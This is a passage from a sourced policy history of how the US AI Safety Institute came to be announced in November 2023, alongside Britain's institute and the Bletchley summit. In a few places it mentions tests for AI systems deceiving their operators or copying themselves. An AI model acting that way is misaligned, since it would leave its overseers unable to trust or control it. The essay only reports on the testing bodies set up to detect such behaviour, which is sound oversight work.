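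Biden couldn't have adopted these proposals on 30 October because only Congress could give an agency the power to refuse a licence, and its debate was still at an early stage. In his June 2024 interview with the Washington AI Network, Buchanan called the limits of what the government can compel "ultimately a congressional question". He was asked about training data, but the same limit applies to licences.

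In April 2023, Anthropic had made a more modest proposal, that Congress give NIST more money to expand its work on measuring what AI systems can do and how they fail. Anthropic argued that the government can't regulate these systems well until someone can measure them reliably. Of that year's proposals, this one most resembles what the administration did, except that Biden had no new money to give.

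The Energy Department was another candidate to lead the testing, and unlike a licensing agency it already existed. The main argument for choosing it was its laboratories' weapons expertise. The institute did use some of that expertise. Buchanan said in December 2024 that employees at AI companies felt they knew too little about biological risks and welcomed help from Energy and Defense Department experts, according to *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank. This suggests that an institute outside the Energy Department could still use its experts.

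The United States could also have relied on Britain, where Sunak wanted to create a hub for AI safety, though this was more a possibility than something an American had proposed. It would have saved the cost of a second institute, and British testers could in principle have examined American models. Buchanan and Kelly later gave reasons that count against relying on Britain, though neither was discussing that option. Buchanan argued that the United States had an "indispensable role" because American companies were building the technology. Kelly described protecting national security and public safety as "a pretty core government function" in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). Some tests for weapons risks also depend on secrets that a government might hesitate to share even with a close ally.

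### Why an institute inside Commerce

Officials have not published a memo comparing these options. Buchanan and Kelly have explained some advantages of the final arrangement, but only after the institute had begun work.

Buchanan explained the choice of NIST by its lack of power over companies. When his interviewer at the December 2024 event, Gregory Allen, pointed out that the institute was at NIST, Buchanan replied that NIST was "totally non-regulatory". He said that companies worked with the institute on a "100 percent voluntary basis" and that nothing it produced was binding. An institute with no power to punish anyone fits his view that safety can help industry. He compared AI with the early railways, where companies and the government eventually agreed on safety standards and trains could then run faster as well as more safely.

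This evidence calls for some caution. Buchanan was speaking six weeks before Donald Trump took office, and Trump had promised to revoke the order. Buchanan was trying to persuade a Republican administration to keep the institute, so he had a strong incentive to stress how little it could force companies to do. Still, his description was accurate, and the Biden administration had taken the same voluntary approach with the companies in July 2023.

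Kelly told Allen in July 2024 that it was unusual for one government body to combine testing, guidance and research, and that NIST's long record in science was "part and parcel" of why the institute was there. Researchers did not yet understand why models produced some of their outputs or which safeguards worked best. Guidance written only once would soon be out of date, so she wanted testing, guidance and research to inform one another. On this argument, a pure regulator would have been a poor choice even if Congress had been willing to create one, because nobody knew how to write the standards it would have had to enforce.

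Another advantage of choosing NIST can be inferred from the order. The Commerce Secretary already oversaw the Bureau of Industry and Security, so with the institute at NIST, the same secretary could supervise both those writing the guidance and those questioning companies about it. If the Energy Department had taken over the guidance, two cabinet departments would have had to agree on each change. Someone in the White House probably noticed this, but neither Buchanan nor Kelly gave it as a reason for the choice.

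### Three accounts of the institute's origin

Buchanan's statement that the institute "came out of the executive order" has the strongest support. The Commerce Department gave the same explanation in a February 2024 release, in which Kelly called the order's tasks the institute's "first priority". But the order alone doesn't explain why there was an institute, since NIST could have given the tasks to its existing staff.

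In July 2024, Allen asked Kelly whether the institute concentrated on the most advanced AI, and she said this was partly due to "our origin story". She divided the order into three parts. Much of it, she said, was meant to encourage innovation, for example by funding research and attracting skilled people. Another part dealt with uses of AI in areas such as lending and hiring, where regulators already had legal powers. The institute was responsible for the third part, which covered the frontier models on which these products run.

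Kelly's reasoning explains the gap the institute was supposed to fill. A financial regulator can act if a bank uses a chatbot to turn down loan applicants unfairly, but it has neither the job nor the expertise to find out whether the underlying model can also help someone design a pathogen. Kelly had helped write the order, so she was better placed than most to know what it was intended to do.

The three-part division is Kelly's summary, however, and NIST's assignments don't all fit in one part. They included advice on differential privacy, work on detecting synthetic content and help for federal agencies using ordinary AI systems. In the same conversation, Kelly listed guidance on synthetic content among the institute's work. So the order's structure gave the institute a reason to focus on frontier models, but someone still had to choose that focus from a longer list of assignments.

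Reich gave a different account in March 2025. He said the Biden administration had negotiated with the heads of AI companies in 2023 for access to their newest models before release, so that the government could test them. The institute's "main aspiration", he said, was to design and run the tests for these voluntary commitments. He thought the negotiations had probably been easy, because a company that let an official body test its models could say it was not "grading our own homework", which might help it if something later went wrong.

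The commitments don't support the first part of this, since neither the July version, which OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces in full, nor the September version promises the government access to unreleased models. Reich's list of risks to be tested also appears to combine two documents. He included self-replication, which is in the commitments, and nuclear weapons, which are in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model but not in the commitments.

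Buchanan's later remarks also suggest that the fifteen companies that signed the commitments had not all promised the government access. In December 2024 he said that the institute's experts had impressed two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, enough that they offered their systems for testing before release. He presented the two agreements as a new and voluntary choice. If all fifteen had already promised access, he would probably have described the two companies as keeping their word.

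Reich could still be right, because officials and chief executives talked for months and the companies may have informally promised access without its appearing in the published text. But his account can't establish that they did, since he told his audience that he "didn't have any direct insight into those negotiations". More likely, he mistook a later promise for part of the original agreement. By July 2024, three months after Reich joined the institute, Kelly was saying that all the leading frontier developers had committed to work with it on tests before release.

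Reich's account is still useful because it draws attention to a gap in the order. The order asked NIST for guidelines on testing, but it doesn't explain why testing companies' models became one of the institute's main activities. The commitments had at least created a demand for outside testers, and an institute with access to government specialists was an obvious candidate. The White House may have planned it this way in the summer of 2023, but the evidence for that is Reich's recollection of events he did not witness.

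### When officials chose the name

The public record does not show who proposed the institute, who named it, or when. The name does not appear in either the order or the Commerce Department's 30 October announcement.

Officials may have decided on the institute late, perhaps after Sunak had announced a British body with the same name. Or they may have already decided and saved the news for Harris's visit to London. By one later account, American officials had told Britain of their plans months in advance. If so, they left the institute out of the order on purpose, or at least had plenty of time to include it. The order's passing mention of "institutions" for testing AI is consistent with either explanation.

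Early press coverage did not always use the institute's name. On 3 November, two days after the announcement, Landers and Barr wrote that Biden's plan included "a task force run by the Department of Commerce" to study trends in AI. They probably meant the institute, because the order does not create such a task force in the department.

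## Britain's summit and its own safety institute

The British institute began as a taskforce with a different purpose. Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in March 2023, named after the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and committed an initial £100 million to it on 24 April. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go on "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", and the first trials in public services were expected within six months. Ministers also wanted Britain to be a "global standard bearer for AI safety", but they wrote more about economic growth and building Britain's own AI capabilities.

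They modelled the taskforce on the one for Covid-19 vaccines, and the new taskforce reported directly to Sunak and the technology secretary. In May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. By the time he went to Washington in June, safety had become his main theme.

### Sunak's June visit to Washington

On 7 June, shortly before he met Biden at the White House, Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety that autumn. He had hoped for more than a summit. ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) mentions hopes for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, also lists a global AI watchdog among his proposals in its preview of the visit, *Sunak Meets with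 Biden*.

The UK government's official announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, mentions neither the regulator nor the research centre. It offers other countries a place to work on "a shared approach". Biden seems to have supported the summit and a leading British role in general. Ten days later, British officials said he had noted that Britain was "well-placed to lead the international effort on AI safety". This is their paraphrase, and it doesn't commit the United States to accepting any British body's authority.

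Sunak held the summit in autumn because he wanted governments to meet before AI companies released their next models. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped prepare the summit as Sunak's representative, explained this to MPs on 8 November, in the session published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of about $60 million. Clifford expected the models of 2024 to cost between 10 and 100 times as much, and neither governments nor developers could predict what those models would be able to do.

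### Hogarth's team and its access to models

On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual report on AI, to chair the taskforce. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models. Safety research was now "a key focus" for the months before the summit.

The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* also reports that AI companies had agreed to give the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Hogarth later named Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. By the British account, Anthropic and OpenAI, both American companies, had offered a foreign government access that their July commitments to the White House did not include.

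Clifford told MPs in November that officials were still negotiating detailed access agreements with the three companies, because these raised difficult questions about trade secrets and security. Britain had not asked for the model weights. It wanted to test each model in the form the public would get, so a chatbot could be tested through a chat window, while a model that anyone could download would need testing in full. The companies also had to keep the testers' questions out of the training of future models, because a British expert's questions about biological weapons might otherwise teach those models about them.

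Hogarth had to build the team almost from nothing. He published his first progress report on 7 September, under the taskforce's new name (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). In it he wrote that when he arrived in June, the technology department employed one frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience, among roughly 1,500 civil servants. Eleven weeks later his researchers had more than 50 years of experience between them. His advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists in AI, and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

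The taskforce also relied on outside groups, including Jeff Alstott's team at RAND and ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested, before release, whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems could copy themselves and adapt. Alstott was therefore preparing to work with British officials in the same month he gave American senators the proposals that parts of Biden's order resemble.

According to the summary of the second progress report by Hogarth (2023), the research team had tripled its capacity by 30 October, with 150 years of combined experience and 11 partner organizations. Measuring the team in years of experience makes it look larger than it was. In early 2024, when the total had passed 165 years, the AI Safety Institute had two dozen researchers, so the team was probably a little smaller at the time of the summit.

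### The "world's first AI Safety Institute"

The press reported the institute's name before Sunak announced it. In October, Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit* summarized a Guardian report on a draft summit agenda. The draft referred to an "AI Safety Institute" that would help national security agencies evaluate frontier models. The government tried to play this down.

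On 26 October, Sunak (2023) confirmed the plan in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* and called the institute the world's first of its kind. The British name was therefore public before the American one, and officials in Washington could have known it before the speech. They may already have chosen a name for their own institute, so this doesn't prove that they borrowed the British one.

Sunak argued that only the companies developing AI were testing its safety, and that they should not be "marking their own homework". He said only governments could properly assess risks to national security, but he did not want to rush into regulation because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet fully understand. Kelly later defended the American institute's mixture of testing and research on similar grounds.

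The details came a week later in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper that the government presented to Parliament on 2 November. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would test advanced systems, carry out basic research on AI safety, and pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. The first tests would probably cover four areas:

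- misuse, such as help with cybercrime, disinformation or acquiring weapons
- harm to society, including bias, manipulation and effects on democracy
- the strength of a system's safeguards, which testers would try to break
- loss of human control, for example through a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself

The British institute would run tests itself, a more direct job than the one Biden had just given NIST, but it had no more power over the companies than NIST did. It was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe, and had no responsibility for release decisions. The department also accepted that tests might fail to find the limits of what a model could do.

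Emran Mian, the official in charge of digital technologies at the department, told the same committee of MPs that the British institute's £100 million covered that financial year and the next. The government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. The paper gives no annual figure, but an even split of the £100 million would be £50 million a year. The institute would also have priority on a publicly funded network of supercomputers worth £300 million.

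The taskforce became the institute on the day the paper came out. Hogarth stayed on as chair and his researchers formed its first staff. The department kept the taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities, so by November the institute retained little of the purpose ministers had described in April. When an MP asked whether the institute was now fully operational, Mian said there was "definitely more for us to do in the build".

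The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, claims some credit for the idea. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023), then its president, wrote that Carnegie "helped sketch out the possibility of an AI institute" and advised on how it might succeed. He doesn't name the country, but he almost certainly meant the British institute, because the sentence just before describes Carnegie's staff working "with the UK" on the summit. The claim is not evidence that Carnegie had a part in the American institute, and Cuéllar doesn't explain how much of the British design came from Carnegie.

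### What the summit produced

On 1 November, the first day of the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether people cause it deliberately or lose control of a system. It expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The countries agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, including tools for safety testing and "relevant public sector capability". This wording allowed for a government testing body but did not require one. Clifford told MPs that the declaration was not a treaty and created no formal obligations. He also admitted that in the summer the organizers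 would probably have been happy just to get AI safety onto the international agenda.

The second day's agreement on testing had fewer participants. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States) and the European Union. Clifford counted nine companies: the seven that had made commitments to the White House in July, plus France's Mistral AI and Elon Musk's xAI. China did not attend. Cuéllar wrote that 28 governments, including China, had joined the testing commitment, but he seems to have confused it with the declaration. According to Clifford, the organizers had always planned this session for "like-minded" countries with a history of security cooperation, and China's absence did not reflect a disagreement.

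Clifford called the testing agreement a "landmark" and said the companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models for the most extreme risks before release. The published statement was weaker and did not commit any company to hand over a model. In it, governments and companies "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and the governments planned to invest in their own testing staff and to share results where they safely could. Clifford conceded the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", although he believed they had joined in good faith.

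The summit's other main result was a report on the state of scientific knowledge about advanced AI, which Bengio agreed to chair. Sunak had proposed it in his speech, inspired by the UN's climate science panel. Each country would nominate experts, preferably without large commercial interests, and the British institute would house the secretariat. The report was to summarize existing research without recommending policies. Bengio's group had only about six months until the next summit, in South Korea. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) confirms that the group's report came out before that meeting.

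### Could Britain have tested models for everyone?

Sunak's hopes for a global regulator in Britain had faded by the autumn, but he still wanted an international role for his testers. In October his advisers travelled to China, the EU and the United States to negotiate the summit's declaration. They also promoted the British taskforce for a global role, according to the Guardian report that Computing summarized. Sunak's speech suggests that he wanted the testers to help countries work together to make sure AI systems were safe before their release. He called such cooperation his "ultimate goal" and offered the British institute's work to the world to support it.

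If other governments had accepted the British team as their international hub for testing, a company in California, for example, would have given the team access to a model once it was trained. British experts would have checked whether the model could, say, help someone plan a biological attack, and shared their findings with the other governments. The arrangement was attractive because few governments had such experts, and the company would have faced one set of tests instead of ten.

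A British hub would have been awkward for Washington. Eight of the nine companies that Clifford counted were American. The exception was Mistral, though Google's DeepMind had its headquarters in London. A foreign government would have been the first to officially examine what these companies were about to sell. Its findings could have shaped how other countries treated American products, and the United States would have depended on an ally for information about threats to its own security. Britain had little economic leverage to offset these concerns. Its AI industry attracted $4.4 billion of investment in 2022, less than a tenth of the American total, according to Bloomberg News' *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). How much these concerns influenced American officials can only be inferred, but Bloomberg reported that they were reluctant to give up much of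 the leadership on AI.

The testing statement of 2 November divided the work of testing between countries. Governments would see to outside testing of frontier models "developed within their countries", in collaboration with others where appropriate. This made the United States mainly responsible for OpenAI's next model and France for Mistral's. Governments also kept the right to protect their citizens from models developed elsewhere. Britain could therefore still test an American model if the company cooperated, but its tests would not replace American ones.

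British ministers kept using the word "hub". The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, published the same day, described a "new global hub" for testing. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, was more modest in her letter to a House of Lords committee, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023). She described a global hub "for safety research", which other countries could welcome without giving up their own testing. By then the United States had announced its own institute, and the British launch announcement listed it as a partner.

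## The announcement of 1 November 2023 and the reasons for its timing

At 09:22 on Wednesday 1 November, more than four hours before Harris announced the American institute, *Vice president Harris sets out measures to limit risk of ‘existential’ AI* (Hughes, 2023) previewed her speech and reported the White House's assurance that the institute would work alongside its British counterpart. Raimondo then announced the institute at the Bletchley summit, and Harris did so in the early afternoon at the US Embassy in London, about 50 miles to the south.

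The news may have been out even earlier. Eugene Daniels and Vincent Manancourt wrote in Politico that day that the outlet had reported it first. The Tech Oversight Project, an American advocacy group, later reprinted their story in full as *FLASHBACK* (2024) while promoting Harris's presidential campaign.

### From the trip notice to the summit's second day

Harris's office announced her trip on 26 October, the day Sunak announced his institute. In *Statement by Press Secretary to the Vice President Kirsten Allen*, Allen (2023) said that Harris would give a "major policy speech" in London on 1 November and represent the United States at Bletchley on 2 November. Downing Street therefore had at least six days' warning that she would speak elsewhere on the summit's opening day. Allen promised news of "steps we are taking" on AI but did not mention an institute. Reporters already expected Biden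 to issue his order just before the summit, according to AP's *Harris will attend an AI summit at a UK estate*.

On 30 October the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Raimondo had been a leader in shaping the G7 code, according to *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the U.S. Department of Commerce release that announced the institute two days later. Harris spoke beside Biden at the signing. A Financial Times column quotes her as saying that America could build global consensus on AI "in a way that no other country can". She arrived in Britain on 31 October.

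Most of the exact times for 1 and 2 November come from pool reports, the notes that one travelling journalist shares with the rest of the press. *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023) covers the London events, and *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023* (Green, 2023) covers Harris's day at Bletchley. The official transcript, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), gives the start and end times of her speech.

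The time of Raimondo's speech is less certain. The Reuters report *US to launch its own AI safety institute* (Sandle and Shepardson, 2023) is marked as published at 07:20, with no time zone. This is probably US Eastern time, or 11:20 in Britain, because 07:20 in Britain would be very early for a summit speech.

| Time (GMT) | Place | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November, 09:22 | Online | A newspaper reports the planned institute | Hughes |
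| Probably by 11:20 | Bletchley Park | Raimondo announces the institute | Sandle and Shepardson |
| 13:16 | London | Reporters receive a White House note on the aims of Harris's speech | Bilbassy-Charters |
| 13:43 to 13:59 | US Embassy, London | Harris announces the institute | Harris |
| 17:39 | 10 Downing Street | Reporters enter the room where Harris and Sunak are to meet | Bilbassy-Charters |
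| 2 November, 11:54 | Bletchley Park | Harris arrives at the summit | Green |
| 16:57 | Bletchley Park | Harris's motorcade leaves | Green |

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) and the Commerce Department's release also came out on 1 November, but neither gives a time. Officials had probably shared at least some of the fact sheet's contents with reporters by 09:22, since Hughes already had the point about working with Britain.

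Harris announced the institute on 1 November, the day before she reached Bletchley. Accounts often wrongly place her announcement at the summit. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit*, for example, places it in a speech there on 1 November. The mistake is easy to make because Raimondo did announce the institute at Bletchley that day, and the White House listed it among Harris's initiatives. Harris probably also talked about it at Bletchley, since a White House note in Green's reports lists it among the points she planned to raise in the summit's closed sessions.

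Officials also differed on whether the institute already existed. Harris said that she and Biden "have established" it. The White House wrote in its fact sheet that the administration "is establishing" it, and used "launching" in *ICYMI*, a summary of the speech archived by The American Presidency Project. The Commerce Department wrote that it "will establish" the institute. Commerce's wording was the most accurate, because the institute had no director until February 2024.

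### Harris's speech at the embassy

Harris spoke for about 15 minutes to some 250 guests, including the former prime minister Theresa May. She took no questions, according to Burland's *Vice President Harris Gives Major Speech On AI In London* (2023). Burland wondered why the summit was being held in Britain and not in California or Washington.

Harris mentioned the institute in only one sentence of her speech. Her other announcements included draft rules for the government's own use of AI and a $200 million pledge from ten foundations. She also said that 30 countries had joined an American declaration on military AI, although the fact sheet lists 31.

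Harris spent more of the speech on what "AI safety" ought to mean. She accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could threaten all of humanity. But she asked whether it was not also "existential" for an older man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, or for a young father to go to prison because of biased facial recognition. She wanted the term to cover the "full spectrum" of risks, including harms like these to individuals.

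Sunak had put more weight on extreme risks. ITPro Today's *World leaders are gathering* contrasts his warning that humanity could lose control of AI with the White House's concern for bias, jobs and national security. But Clifford, Sunak's summit representative, told reporters at Bletchley that the distinction between short-term and long-term risks was "overblown", because companies were already training much more powerful models.

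That evening Sunak told Harris that her speech had been "incredibly significant", according to the transcript, *Remarks by Vice President Harris and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023).

### Raimondo's prepared text and what reporters heard

The Commerce Department published Raimondo's speech, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (Raimondo, 2023), only "as prepared for delivery". In it, she welcomes the British institute, announces the American one and promises a formal partnership between them. She mentions competition only briefly, saying that "even as nations compete vigorously", they must look for global solutions to global problems.

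Harris was blunter in press reports. Bloomberg News quotes her as saying "we will compete as nations". An earlier Bloomberg story, *Kamala Harris Will Lay Out AI Strategy in London Speech* (2023), describes her as reminding other countries that they will continue to "compete vigorously on AI". The quotations may be two parts of one sentence or two reporters' versions of the same words.

In the prepared text, Raimondo urges countries to look past competition, whereas reporters heard her say she expects it. The difference is small, because both stories also report her calling for global solutions. She may not have been thinking of Britain, since China's vice minister of science and technology spoke from the same stage. The phrase is therefore weak evidence that the Americans had come to outdo their hosts.

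Her other departures from the prepared text concerned the consortium of outside partners that the institute was to recruit. She told the audience that she would "almost certainly be calling on many of you" to join. She said the private sector had to "step up" because the government could not do the work alone. A shorter Reuters report by Sandle and Holton, *U.S. to launch its own AI Safety Institute*, also quotes her as saying "we have to get to work together".

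Later writers have sometimes treated the prepared text as a transcript. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, a 2023 commentary, quotes the prepared sentence on competition as what Raimondo "declared" on stage. The reporters who covered the speech are a better guide to what she said.

### Did the two governments plan it together?

The most reassuring explanation for Britain is that the two governments had agreed the Americans would announce their institute at the summit. An unnamed British official told Bloomberg News that the United States had informed Britain of its plans months earlier and that the announcement was meant to coincide with the summit. An unnamed American official said the administration had worked very closely with Britain on the summit and the policy announcements.

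The documents support part of this. The Commerce Department said in its release that the announcement "coincides with" Raimondo's attendance at the summit. In its fact sheet, the White House named Britain's planned institute as a partner, and Raimondo's prepared text included a promise of a formal partnership. It would have been rash to promise this at Sunak's summit without first talking to his officials. The British government listed the American institute as a partner when it launched its own on 2 November. Raimondo kept the promise in April 2024, when the two governments signed a memorandum. At the signing, in *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, she called it the "culmination" of what she had committed to at Bletchley.

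British ministers defended the Americans. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told Bloomberg TV that the two countries were "working hand in glove". James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, said "this isn't about hoarding, this is about sharing", according to TIME's *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023). When Politico suggested to Sunak that Washington had upstaged him with the executive order, he replied "actually the opposite". At his closing press conference he called the American institute "a very welcome development" and said the Americans expected to work closely with Britain's, which was what he had wanted from the summit.

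This evidence makes it very likely that the two governments had discussed the institute before 1 November, but it doesn't show how long before. Only the unnamed British official said the discussions went back months, and that official had an obvious reason to deny that an ally had surprised the prime minister. Dowden, Cleverly and Sunak had the same reason to be gracious, and none of them gave a date.

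Sunak announced the British institute in a speech on 26 October, six days before the Americans announced theirs, which let him call it the world's first. If the official was right, this might be why he didn't wait for the summit, though that is speculation.

Advance notice also does not mean that the British agreed to everything Harris did in London. A source in Britain's technology department told Reuters that it was "not necessarily a bad thing" for the Americans to time a "policy blitz" to the summit, but added, "We would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early."

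### A claim to American leadership

Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI* (2023) cites two sources who said Harris had invited a number of research groups to a closed-door event at the embassy on 1 November, so some of them might have to leave Bletchley early. Sachin Dev Duggal, the founder of a London AI company, called this "a huge issue" that undermined the summit's focus.

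It is less clear that this was a rival event, or that anyone left to attend it. Reuters reported only that people might have to leave. The only closed gathering at the embassy that Bilbassy-Charters mentions was a meeting with embassy staff. The two sources may have been describing a separate meeting that the press pool didn't know about, or the speech itself.

The evidence that the White House wanted to claim leadership is much better. In a note that reporters received 27 minutes before the speech, an unnamed White House official wrote that Harris would "re-assert US global leadership on AI" and that the United States could prompt global action as no other country could. The vice president's office sent the note, so it was a statement of policy and not a leak. The fact sheet says her initiatives "demonstrate U.S. leadership". Harris's aides told Politico they wanted the American approach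 to be the blueprint for every country, including Britain. In the speech, Harris said she intended American policies to "serve as a model for global policy".

So American leadership was an openly stated aim of the trip, but that doesn't establish whether the White House pursued it at Sunak's expense. Anand Menon, the director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg News that the Americans "definitely cut across the summit". He called the timing "insensitive" because Sunak was trying to show that Britain was in the lead. Menon was judging how the announcements looked, and he doesn't claim to know what American officials intended.

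Before Harris spoke, some members of Sunak's Conservative Party were suggesting that Washington wanted to overshadow him, according to a Reuters preview by MacAskill. An election was due by January 2025. In Nover's *Did the US steal the UK’s AI thunder?*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, said Sunak needed the summit to "project success at home".

Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, disagreed with British commentators who thought the American institute detracted from Sunak's. He didn't see how anyone could lose when the two institutes were going to collaborate. A Downing Street source also dismissed the question, telling The Independent that Harris's speech was "all part of it" (*Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’ of AI*).

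Bloomberg News reported that Harris spoke at the embassy rather than the conference to get more press attention, and that her team was pleased with the result. The story doesn't attribute the claim about her motive to anyone, but her own speech at the embassy was bound to get more coverage than a turn to speak at Sunak's conference. When she joined him there the next day, she did not speak while the press was in the room.

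The rest of the record makes a deliberate plan to humiliate Sunak seem unlikely. Raimondo announced the US institute at his summit and promised to work with his institute. Harris dined with him that evening, and before leaving Bletchley she praised his "great leadership" in bringing the participants together. An unnamed American official told Politico that the two countries were close allies that agreed on a lot, but that there were "certain issues" on which the whole global community should work together. The official was politely defending Harris's wider definition of AI safety, which suggests that the Americans disagreed with Sunak's emphasis more than they resented his summit.

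### Keeping the testing of American models at home

On 2 November, governments and companies were due to discuss who would test frontier models before release. Britain already had a team that Sunak hoped would become a hub for testing, and the executive order hadn't given the United States an obvious counterpart. Harris and Raimondo supplied one by announcing an institute the day before the discussion. The statement from the session made each government responsible for the models developed in its country.

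This explanation fits the date well, because an announcement two days later would have missed the session. It also fits the Commerce Department's statement in its release that the institute would lead the government's work "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models".

But the evidence is circumstantial. The Politico story that the Tech Oversight Project reprinted comes closest to direct support. It mentions Washington's "nervousness about national security" and the fact that most leading AI companies are American, but as reasons to wonder how well the two institutes would cooperate, not as the reason for creating the American one. The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation, new scientific network* treats the institute as one move in a contest between countries to lead on AI regulation, but this is the reporter's own reading. None of these stories quotes an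 official, even anonymously, who gives the British hub as a motive.

The order itself does not fit this explanation well. If the White House had been anxious for months to have its own testers, Biden could have told NIST to test companies' models in the order he signed on 30 October. Instead, he told the Energy Department to build tools to evaluate models for weapons risks. A second institute also had a drawback for the American companies it might have protected. According to Politico, they privately worried about having to open their models to a growing number of similar bodies around the world.

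### Work that needed an owner

The Commerce Department explained that the institute would carry out the tasks Biden had just given the department. Raimondo's prepared text describes the institute's purpose as to "fulfill priorities of the Executive Order", and the department's release says much the same. A New York Times report, summarized in ABI's *Harris to Announce Steps to Curb Risks of AI*, described Harris's measures as a way to flesh out the order and build its ideals into global standards. In 2024, Buchanan and Kelly also traced the institute to the order.

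The sources for this explanation are mostly named officials and official documents, and their account didn't change between 2023 and 2024. No other explanation has sources this good. But they explain why the Commerce Department needed someone to do the work, not why it announced the institute on 1 November. NIST had 270 days for its main tasks, so it would have lost nothing by naming an institute a week earlier or a month later. The department could have announced the institute on 30 October, when it published a description of its new duties that did not mention one.

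The summit may simply have been the next convenient occasion, since an announcement about AI safety will get more attention at a gathering of ministers and AI executives than in a press release from Washington. Multiple officials told Politico that Harris had pushed for a finished order that she could talk about on her trip. If they were right, the summit influenced the date of the order, which was issued the same week, as well as the date of the announcement.

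### A part for Harris

Harris's aides often say she "doesn't like to come empty handed" on trips, according to the same Politico story. One White House official said that in June she pressed colleagues for a timetable that would finish the order as fast as possible. Sunak had announced the summit that month, though the official didn't connect the two.

Several of the anonymous sources told Politico that Harris had pushed for announcements to make. A vice president's staff have reason to give her credit, but this claim is more specific than general praise. The fact sheet also fits their account, because it lists the institute first among the initiatives that Harris was announcing "as part of her visit", although the Commerce Department was to run the institute.

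The Washington Examiner (2023), a conservative outlet, presented the trip as a chance for Harris to improve her standing before the 2024 election. In a September Monmouth University poll, 36% of respondents approved of her and 56% disapproved. AI was an easier subject for her than migration or abortion, which were also among her responsibilities. David Paleologos, who runs polling at Suffolk University, thought the trip could benefit her if she avoided a serious gaffe. Joel Goldstein, a scholar of the vice presidency, saw it as normal work for a vice president and thought people had overlooked her diplomacy. Neither claimed to know why the White House had scheduled the announcement when it did.

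Raimondo probably spoke more than two hours before Harris. If officials had wanted above all to save the news for Harris, they would have asked Raimondo to wait until the afternoon. Harris also had plenty of other announcements to fill her speech without the institute. Her wish for something to announce can explain why the White House presented the institute as part of her trip, but it is a poor explanation for why the institute existed.

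### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations are compatible because they explain different things. The order's tasks help explain why the Commerce Department wanted an institute, and the wish to keep control of testing American models may have been another reason. The summit and Harris's trip explain the date. What Sunak's officials knew beforehand is a separate question, since the Americans could have told them everything in the summer and still used the summit to claim the lead.

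The accounts conflict over when the Americans decided to create the institute. In *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI 'in the public interest'*, Stickings described it as an imitation of the one Sunak had announced the week before, and the Financial Times column made a similar point. If Washington had told Britain of its plans months earlier, the Americans can't have been reacting to Sunak's speech, though they might still have taken the idea from private talks with British officials.

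The evidence for an early decision is the word of one unnamed British official. The evidence for a late one is that the institute does not appear in the order or the other official texts of late October, but officials would also have left it out if they were saving the news for London. By 1 November the Americans had also chosen NIST as the institute's home, planned a consortium and prepared a promise of partnership with Britain. Officials could have done all that in the six days after Sunak spoke, but it seems more likely that they had started earlier. A dated draft of the fact sheet, or a British note of the conversation in which the Americans gave notice, would settle the question.

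## What the institute was said to be for

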